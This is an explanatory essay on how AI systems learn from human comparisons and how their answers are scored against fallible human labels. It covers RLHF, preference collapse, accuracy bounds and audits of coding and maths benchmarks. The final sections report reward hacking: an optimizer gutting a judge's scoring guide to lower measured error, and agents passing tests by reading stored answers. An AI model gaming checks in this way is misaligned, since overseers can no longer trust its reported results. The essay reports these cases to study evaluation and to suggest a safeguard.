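This is reassuring if we already have a nearly correct model of people, but it doesn't solve Christiano's problem. Hong and colleagues assume that, once we know how people really choose, the true reward is the only one that best explains the data, so they set aside cases where several rewards fit equally well.

Noisy rationality is not even approximately right for the puzzle. If a correct answer has utility 1 and any other answer has utility 0, the best fit is b = 0.074, which gives the three answers probabilities of 32.5, 35 and 32.5 per cent. The KL divergence from people's answers is 0.274, only slightly below the 0.275 for a uniform guess.

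### What raters believe

One way to improve the model of people is to include their beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball, so they rewarded it. If the engineers had known what the viewers believed, they could have attributed the reward to grasping and trained the robot to grasp the ball.

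In Lang and Forré's theory, a person's rating of a video is a sum over its features. Each feature adds the strength of the person's belief that it is present, multiplied by how much they value it. Suppose a viewer gives 5 points to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball and moved quickly. The values of grasping and speed add up to 5, but we can't tell how much each is worth. If the viewer then gives 4 points to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball slowly, grasping must be worth 4 and speed 1. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the values when the person's beliefs about the videos cover enough combinations of features.

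However, the calculation requires us to know what people believe. For the vault with the fake diamond, we would have to know that people think the real one is still there. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to help represent such beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

Raters' choices may also depend on their beliefs about what will happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who prefers the long road may like a gentle drive, or may doubt that the car can stay on the short one.

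In a simpler example, a safe action always earns 0 points. A risky action leads to a second choice, which earns 10 points if the program chooses well and loses 10 if it doesn't. If the program chooses badly with probability p, the risky action earns 10 − 20p points on average. A rater who thinks p is 0.1 values the action at 8 points and recommends it. If p is really 0.7, following the recommendation loses 4 points on average.

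In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed what raters believed about a program's abilities and found a statistically significant change in their preferences. In simulations, training often gave worse results when raters assumed the program would behave perfectly. So a method that ignores these beliefs can treat a judgement about the program's competence as a statement about what people want.

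### Means mistaken for ends

People also choose things for their consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

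They show how badly an assistant can go wrong with an example that has three states, which we can think of as home, an airport and a holiday. A day at home is worth 0 points, a day at the airport −1 and a day on holiday 100. A traveller who wants to leave home gets the chance on one day in a hundred, on average. They then spend a day at the airport and a day on holiday before returning home. The traveller does best by leaving whenever possible, which earns 99 points every 102 days, or 0.97 a day.

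Now suppose that raters compare single steps and judge each one by the reward still to come. They would rate arriving at the airport highly because the holiday is a day away. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards then assigns each state its long-term value plus a constant. The airport scores 97.1 points above home and the holiday 99.0 points above it. An assistant that maximised these scores would keep the traveller at the airport forever, earning −1 a day, the worst possible result.

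Even a much smaller mistake can make staying at the airport score higher than travelling. If the learned reward is right except that it gives the airport 5 points, staying there earns 5 points a day under that reward and travelling earns about 1. The example is deliberately extreme, because the best state is hard to revisit and the state leading to it is easy to stay in. When raters compare longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and long-term value. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in realistic settings, but have proved the result only for this kind of example.

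### From comparisons to rewards

Language model developers use this kind of inference when they train on people's comparisons of answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, they first fit a reward to the comparisons and then train the model to earn more of it. The first step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which says that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

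P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. This is noisy rationality with two options and b = 1. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the reward for A is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

In the second step, simply maximising the reward would make the model give A every time, even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π is the model's policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty, training maximises

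average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

The best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model gives A and B half the time each, and raters choose A 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the trained model also gives A 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98.3 per cent of the time. When the starting model gives every answer equally often, the penalty weight has the same effect as temperature in the chess experiments.

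Starting policies are rarely even, and that has an effect of its own. In each row below, 60 per cent of raters prefer A:

| Starting model gives A | Penalty weight | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 93.1% |
| 10% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 86.5% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for cases where the trained model practically ignores a minority's preference. The paper focuses on collapse caused by a lopsided starting model, which can happen even if the reward represents the raters perfectly. The starting model can also override the majority, as when the trained model gives A, the majority's choice, only 14.3 per cent of the time. A small penalty weight reduces the starting model's influence but exaggerates the raters' majority in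 the trained model's answers.

### Preference matching

To make a model reproduce the split, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Training then maximises the average of r(x,y) − log π(y|x). If π* is the policy proportional to exp(r), this average equals a constant minus KL(π, π*), so it is highest when π equals π*. With a reward gap of 0.405, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time, however often the starting model gave it. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference matching*. They prove that no other bonus based only on an answer's probability achieves it, except those that add terms with no effect on the result.

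The method had a problem with real text because most possible strings of words are nonsense, and a bonus for variety encourages the model to produce them. Perplexity, a measure of unnatural text, rose from about 7 to over 2,300 for a small language model. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the bonus only for answers that the starting model was reasonably likely to give, and used the usual penalty for the rest.

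They trained two language models on a public dataset of 112,000 examples and compared the results with those from ordinary RLHF. For pairs of answers, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and those implied by the reward. The divergence was lower than with ordinary RLHF, at 1.57 instead of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 instead of 1.16 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. With rewards ten times as large, the improvement for Llama was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. Llama's answers also became more than twice as long in the main comparison, and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

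The method moved the models in the intended direction, but a divergence of 1.57 is still far from a match. On pairs where the reward implies an even split, a model that always gave the same answer would have a divergence of only 0.69. The measure also compares the probabilities of two exact texts, which depend on their length and wording as well as the opinions they express. The target was the learned reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models came closer to matching people.

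### One better answer or two groups

Whether a model should match a 60–40 split depends on what produced it. Perhaps A is better and each rater has a 60 per cent chance of noticing, or perhaps 60 per cent of people like A and the other 40 per cent like B:

| Situation and purpose | Always give A | Give A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A is better, and users want the better answer | Right 100% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
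| Tastes differ, and the model gives one person one answer | Pleases 60% of people | Pleases 52% of people |
| Tastes differ, and the model has to represent the group | Distance of 0.40 from the group | Distance of 0 |

When a question has one better answer, ignoring the minority removes errors. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and want models to match the split in people's preferences only for questions without a single correct answer. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

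But differences in taste alone don't justify matching. If a model suggesting a drink to one person can't find out what that person likes, it should suggest the most popular option, like the company choosing a single logo. If it can ask, it can suggest a drink that each person likes.

The comparisons alone don't show which situation applies. Asking the same raters twice would help distinguish guesses from settled tastes, but a consistent mistake would still look like a settled taste. In the puzzle, most people would choose "10 cents" over "5 cents", so a model trained with a small penalty weight would give the wrong answer almost every time.

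### Preferences as a probability distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret the reward differently. They suppose that each rater has an *implicit preference distribution*, p*, which gives every possible answer a probability. The rater prefers A to B with probability

p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with p* in place of exp(r). Dumoulin and colleagues prove that fitting a reward to such comparisons is the same as estimating p*, because the loss is lowest when exp(r) is proportional to p*. They also simulated 32,768 comparisons from a distribution with one tall, narrow peak and one low, broad peak, and trained a small network to predict the comparisons. The learned reward reproduced both peaks.

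On this reading, a reward fitted to comparisons is the logarithm of a probability, and a model can use the estimated distribution directly as its policy, which gives the same result as preference matching. Always giving the answer with the highest reward means taking the mode of that distribution, as it did for the puzzle. Nothing in the mathematics makes either p* or the shares 60, 35 and 5 a measure of what is good for people.

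The result also depends on raters choosing as the formula describes. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions about raters can produce badly trained models, and that this may happen when people have diverse views.

In an invented example, half of the raters have preferences for A, B and C in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, and the other half have preferences in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. Together, the raters split 50–50 on every pair. A reward fitted to the pooled comparisons is therefore the same for all three answers, and the estimated distribution gives each of them a third. But the average of the raters' own distributions is about 40 per cent for A, 19 for B and 40 for C. The model would give the compromise answer, B, far more often than the raters would on average, even though every rater follows the formula exactly.

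## How to judge correctness when the yardstick is human answers

Often, people's answers are the only thing available to check a model's answers against. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues give an example of how little this check may reveal about the model's accuracy. Each item has two possible answers, the gold labels are right 90 per cent of the time, and a model agrees with them 90 per cent of the time. The model could be right about every item, or about only 80 per cent of them.

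Suppose the labels are wrong on 100 of 1,000 items. A model that is always right disagrees with those 100 labels and scores 90 per cent. A model that repeats all 100 mistakes and makes 100 of its own on correctly labelled items also scores 90 per cent, but it is right on only 800 items.

### From agreement to accuracy

Write a for the share of items whose label is correct, g for the share on which the model agrees with the label, and s for the share on which model and label are both wrong. With two possible answers, a model that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. The model is therefore right when it agrees with a correct label, which happens on a share g − s of the items, and when it disagrees with a wrong one, which happens on a share 1 − a − s. Its true accuracy is the sum:

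t = 1 + g − a − 2s.

The shared errors s can't exceed 1 − a, because the labels aren't wrong more often than that. They can't be negative either, and if g is larger than a they must be at least g − a, because the model then agrees with more labels than are correct. Putting these limits into the formula gives

a + g − 1 ≤ t ≤ 1 − |a − g|,

provided that a and g are both at least one half. (The same limits hold with more than two possible answers. The formula for t then gives only the highest accuracy possible for a given s, because a model can disagree with a wrong label and still be wrong.)

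With labels that are right 90 per cent of the time, the possible accuracies are:

| Agreement with the labels | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

A human simulator can score higher than a model that is always right, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate model. We can be sure the higher-scoring model is more accurate only if its lead is more than twice the labels' error rate, or 20 percentage points in this example. The error rate is doubled because a wrong label can count the better model's right answer as wrong and also count the worse model's wrong answer as right.

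Knowing the raters better doesn't help much. Dawid and Skene's method might give us a very good estimate of a, but neither a nor g determines s. As Resnick and colleagues point out, we need an assumption about how the model's errors relate to the labels' errors.

The most convenient assumption is that they are unrelated, so that the model errs equally often whether the label is right or wrong. Then g = at + (1 − a)(1 − t), and solving for t gives

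t = (a + g − 1) / (2a − 1).

If a is 0.90 and g is 0.85, the model's accuracy is about 94 per cent, near the top of the possible range of 75 to 95. Under this assumption g rises with t, so a more accurate model scores higher on average, even against faulty labels. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that a similar result holds for training. If labels are wrong purely by chance, the errors don't change the expected ranking of the candidate models.

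Resnick and colleagues describe a correction by Lam and Stork (2003) that also assumes unrelated errors. They think this assumption is generally unsafe, since programs may rely on different features of an item than people do. It is even harder to defend for a model trained on human labels, because training rewards the model for predicting its raters' mistakes, and the people who label the test items often come from the same pool as those raters.

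### Two questions to ask before scoring

Resnick and colleagues suggest choosing a scoring method based on two properties of the task. The first, *objectivity*, is whether each item has a correct answer regardless of what the raters think. The second, *equanimity*, is whether an error is equally serious on clear-cut and borderline items.

Their examples show that the answers can depend on who is asking. Reading a scan is an objective task, because a tumour is either present or not. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether or not most radiologists would have spotted it. But the hospital may face more legal trouble if 90 per cent of radiologists would have found it than if 60 per cent would have. Comment moderation is less clearly objective. A company may hold that its rules settle whether each comment is "dehumanising", and that raters who disagree are having trouble applying them.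 Or it may hold that a comment is more dehumanising if 90 per cent of raters call it that than if 60 per cent do.

| | Errors cost the same on every item | Errors on clear-cut items cost more |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct answer exists** | Score against the correct answers | Score against individual raters |
| **No correct answer exists** | Score against individual raters | Score against individual raters |

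The top right cell is the least convincing. If only 30 per cent of radiologists would see a tumour, a model that misses it agrees with the other 70 per cent and gets the better score. Resnick and colleagues call their choice pragmatic because it needs only the raters' labels, and they accept that other measures of utility would also fit. A hospital with biopsy results could use them to count errors, and give extra weight to the tumours most radiologists would have found.

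### One rater at a time

For a task without correct answers, they define a model's utility as its expected score against a randomly chosen rater. If score(y, z) is what the model earns for answering y when the rater answers z, its utility on an item is

Σ h(z|x) × score(y, z),

where the sum runs over the rater's possible answers z. Scoring the model against one randomly drawn rater per item therefore gives the right result on average. The proof is short because it mostly restates the definition, so anyone who accepts that definition of utility has to accept the advice. Using several raters per item makes the estimate less variable, as long as we score the model against each of them separately and average the scores.

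Scoring a model against a majority vote gives a different result from scoring it against individual raters. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters would call each comment in a set acceptable, and a model always answers "acceptable". It agrees with 60 per cent of raters. Its expected score is 65 per cent against the majority of three raters and 68 per cent against the majority of five, and it approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows. The score rises even though the model is the same and 40 per cent of raters would still disagree with each decision.

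A majority vote can also reverse the order of two models. In this invented example, 95 per cent of raters agree about each of 40 comments, and raters split 55 to 45 on each of another 60:

| | Matches the majority on clear comments | Matches the majority on split comments | Score against the majority | Average score against single raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 70% | 68% |
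| Model Q | 30 of 40 | 50 of 60 | 80% | 61% |

Model Q scores better when judged against the majority's answers because it does well on the split comments, where nearly half of the raters disagree with the majority. Almost everyone would disagree with its ten errors on clear comments. Resnick and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen with any panel of more than one rater.

The advice has limits because it assumes that every label is a sincere judgement and that the raters represent the people affected by the model's decisions. Accidental errors in labelling can bias the score. Resnick and colleagues cite Sen and colleagues (2015), who found that programs that did well against labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk did worse against labels from other groups of raters.

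### When there is no justified method

The hardest case is a task where correct answers exist but nobody can supply them, and where all errors are equally bad. Resnick and colleagues find no theoretically justified way to score a model on such a task using human labels.

In one simulated case, a model is right on 99 per cent of items. Raters are right on 80 per cent of the items where the correct answer is "yes" and 70 per cent of those where it is "no". The model agrees with a single rater 74 per cent of the time and with the majority of five raters 88 per cent of the time. Even with the most reliable simulated raters, it agrees with a single rater only 94 per cent of the time.

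In these simulations, a larger panel brings the score closer to the truth because each rater is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. On a trick question, where most people answer wrongly, a larger panel moves the score further from the truth. If 60 per cent of raters choose the wrong one of two answers, a correct model agrees with a single rater 40 per cent of the time and with the majority of five only 32 per cent of the time.

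We also cannot rely on the ranking of the models. In another constructed example, one model is right on 74 per cent of items and another on 64 per cent. The better model leads by 61.5 to 61.4 per cent when scored against single raters, but trails by 63.1 to 63.3 when scored against the majority vote of three. Its main strength is on items that only 54 per cent of raters get right, and the vote raises that figure to just 56. The weaker model beats it on items that 90 per cent of raters get right, where the vote raises the figure to 97. The vote therefore increases the weaker model's advantage on the easier items more than the better model's advantage on the harder ones.

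The reversal is tiny, and a real test set would rarely be large enough to detect it. The more important result is that a ten-point lead in accuracy almost disappeared under both methods.

Resnick and colleagues think this case is uncommon in practice. They argue that when nobody can observe the correct answer, the question is usually subjective, and that obvious errors tend to do more harm than borderline ones. That seems reasonable for comments and school essays. But the vault with the fake diamond meets all the conditions, because there is a fact about where the diamond is, people can't check it, and the loss is the same however convincing the fake is. The puzzle would too if nobody could do the subtraction.

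### How many raters a model is worth

A log loss of 0.4 or an agreement of 74 per cent is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Resnick and colleagues compare a model with groups of human raters. The model's *rater equivalence* is the size of the smallest group whose combined labels predict another rater's label as well as the model does.

To calculate it, they set aside one rater's label for each item and draw a group of k other raters. They combine the group's labels into a prediction, then score the group and the model against the label they set aside. They repeat this with different raters and larger groups to find the group size at which the group's score matches the model's. The result need not be a whole number. A value of 1.96 means the model scores as well as a process that uses two raters on 96 per cent of items and one on the rest.

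The method for turning a group's labels into a prediction matters because a poor one makes the group less accurate and the model look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues base the prediction on other items that received the same labels. Suppose two raters have said "yes" and one has said "no". If another "yes" followed those labels on 90 per cent of the other items, they predict 90 per cent, rather than the 67 per cent of raters who said "yes" on this item. They prove that, given enough items, no other way of combining anonymous labels gets a better log loss.

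One of their case studies evaluates a program that estimates the probability that a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. Between 10 and 20 people had labelled each comment. On a random sample of 2,000 comments, the program did as well as 4.24 raters. After an adjustment that made its probabilities match the observed frequencies, it did as well as 7.63. The uncertainty is large because groups of this size improve very little with each extra member. The program's developers had reported that it beat groups of three people but not groups of five. They had treated the majority of ten raters as the truth, and their sample contained more comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked.

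Another study shows that the result depends on how the raters' labels are combined. It tested how well Reddit votes on images predict which of two images a new person will prefer. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet the votes predicted only as well as the combined labels of 2.39 raters. When the researchers used simple shares to combine the raters' labels, the figure rose to 11.41, because a single rater's vote then becomes a prediction of 100 per cent, which log loss penalises severely when it is wrong.

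Rater equivalence measures how well a model predicts raters' answers, so, like agreement, it doesn't measure whether the model is correct. On a varied set of trick questions, a model that knew exactly what share of raters would give each answer to every question would predict raters better than any finite group of people. Its rater equivalence would be infinite, even though it could be wrong on most of the questions.

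### Evidence that can break the tie

To find out where a model falls between a + g − 1 and 1 − |a − g|, we need information that doesn't come from the same raters.

Sometimes the true answer becomes known later. Surgery or a biopsy shows whether a tumour was there, events show whether a forecast was right, and an investigation may show whether a payment was fraudulent. Resnick and colleagues recommend getting such results even if only for a sample of items. The sample can be fairly small. With the true answers to 200 randomly chosen items, we could usually estimate an accuracy of around 90 per cent to within about 4 percentage points. But the sample has to be random. Doctors mostly order biopsies after a suspicious scan, so biopsy records will leave out many tumours that both the radiologists and the model missed.

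In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, without relying on raters' opinions. The check still depends on a person or another program having correctly written the statement being proved. For a set of 68 problems to be checked this way, Epoch AI, a research organisation, took 50 statements from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18, which it considers fairly simple but warns may contain errors.

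Proofs that no computer has checked are less certain. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, only some of which had Lean versions. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company withdrew three a day later because of a sign error in one paper's central argument, on which the other two relied. It also revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs.

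When no outcome or proof is available, experts can recheck the labels. This helps if the experts make fewer mistakes than the original raters, and especially if they make different ones. Extra AI judges are a weaker substitute. When Li and colleagues scored each of their 32 model judges as right or wrong against the gold label, the errors overlapped so much that the panel gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

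Another approach is to test the model on questions that people tend to get wrong but whose answers we know, such as the puzzle or the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A model that copies people will tend to get these wrong too, so even a short test can show whether it is copying people or answering correctly.

Such questions can also help us estimate s. Suppose the model repeats a fraction r of the labels' errors, so that s = r(1 − a). When a and g are both 0.90, accuracy is 1 − 0.2r. If we find 50 wrong labels and the model repeats 15 of them, r is 0.3 and the estimated accuracy is 94 per cent. This works only if the errors we found resemble the ones we didn't. Errors that nobody has noticed are the most likely to differ, and a model trained on human answers may repeat more of them.

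### Rechecking only the disagreements

Experts' time is expensive, so it is tempting to have them recheck only the items on which the model and the label differ. Take 1,000 items with two possible answers each, and suppose the truth is as follows:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 860 | 60 |
| **Model wrong** | 40 | 40 |

The model agrees with the labels on 900 of 1,000 items and is right on 920. An expert correctly rechecks the 100 disagreements, finds that the model was right and the label wrong on 60 of them, and corrects the key. The model's score rises from 90 to 96 per cent, although its true accuracy is 92 per cent. The new score is too high because the expert didn't check the 40 items on which the model and the label made the same mistake.

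This kind of recheck produces a score of t + s, which overstates accuracy by s, the share of shared errors. It can raise the model's score but never lower it. It also leaves the key biased towards the model that guided the recheck. A second model that was right on all 1,000 items would score 96 per cent on the corrected key, the same as the model that made 80 mistakes.

The worst case is a model that repeats every wrong label. It then disagrees with the labels only where it is wrong, so an expert who checks only the disagreements finds no wrong labels and may conclude that every label is correct.

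The remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the agreements. In the example, about 4 in every 100 of them would be errors. Multiplying that rate by the 900 agreements gives an estimate of the 40 shared errors, and subtracting them from the score gives the true accuracy.

### Two audits of answer keys

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that checking disagreements is useful but leaves a gap. The benchmark contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and its answer counts as correct if the code then passes a set of tests. The tests came with the original programmers' fix, so they serve as the gold label here.

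In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 problems (27.6 per cent), which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

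On 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working code. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. On another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

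The 59.4 per cent amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If a programmer can't pass those by doing only what the description asks, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

A model can also pass a faulty test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't, and the model recalled that setting from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. Such a success counts as agreement with the answer key but is poor evidence of how the model would do on a new problem.

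The audit started from o3's failures, so it mainly covered cases in which a model and the key disagreed. Some tests for the other 362 problems may accept code that doesn't work, and this method was unlikely to find them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

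Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark had a similar rate of errors, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

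Scores rose across the board after the correction while the order of the models stayed much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects posts about the benchmark. We'd expect this if the models had often been right where the key was wrong and the errors had affected them all about equally. The errors still mattered, because a company deciding whether a model was good enough for some task would have used the score, not the ranking. A review that begins with problems flagged by AI may also overlook errors that AI systems share with the people who wrote the key.

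### When a model writes the key

Some answer keys come partly from models. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a benchmark for judging the quality of code. Senior engineers scored 15 folders of code, settling disagreements by consensus. The developers then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39 of the 54 folders in the final benchmark.

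Wahi argues against letting a language model make the final judgment, but acknowledges that the benchmark does this for most of its items because the alternative was no benchmark at all.

If the model's scores on the 39 folders are also within 0.3 of what the engineers would have given, the average error over all 54 can be off by at most 0.3 × 39/54, or about 0.22. A judge with a measured error of 0.96 would then have a true error between 0.74 and 1.18. But the developers tuned the model on the 15 folders that people had scored, so its scores may well be further from the engineers' on the other 39. A judge that resembles the labelling model will also tend to share its mistakes and so look more accurate than it is, as in the worst case for the bounds on agreement.

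The mistakes matter more when a program uses the score to improve something. In Wahi's systems, one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the version that scored best. For one task, a data-loading bug flipped some of the human reviewers' decisions, and the program deleted correct rules from the instructions to match the errors. Another time, it replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's own ratings had been.

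Wahi also reports agents that passed every test by reading stored copies of the answers; their real pass rate was 68 per cent. The paper is one engineer's account of systems in use at work, with as few as nine cases in some test sets and one run per result, so it can't show how common such failures are. But it suggests an easy safeguard: plant a few cases that no honest attempt can pass, so that a perfect score reveals that the agent had found the answers.
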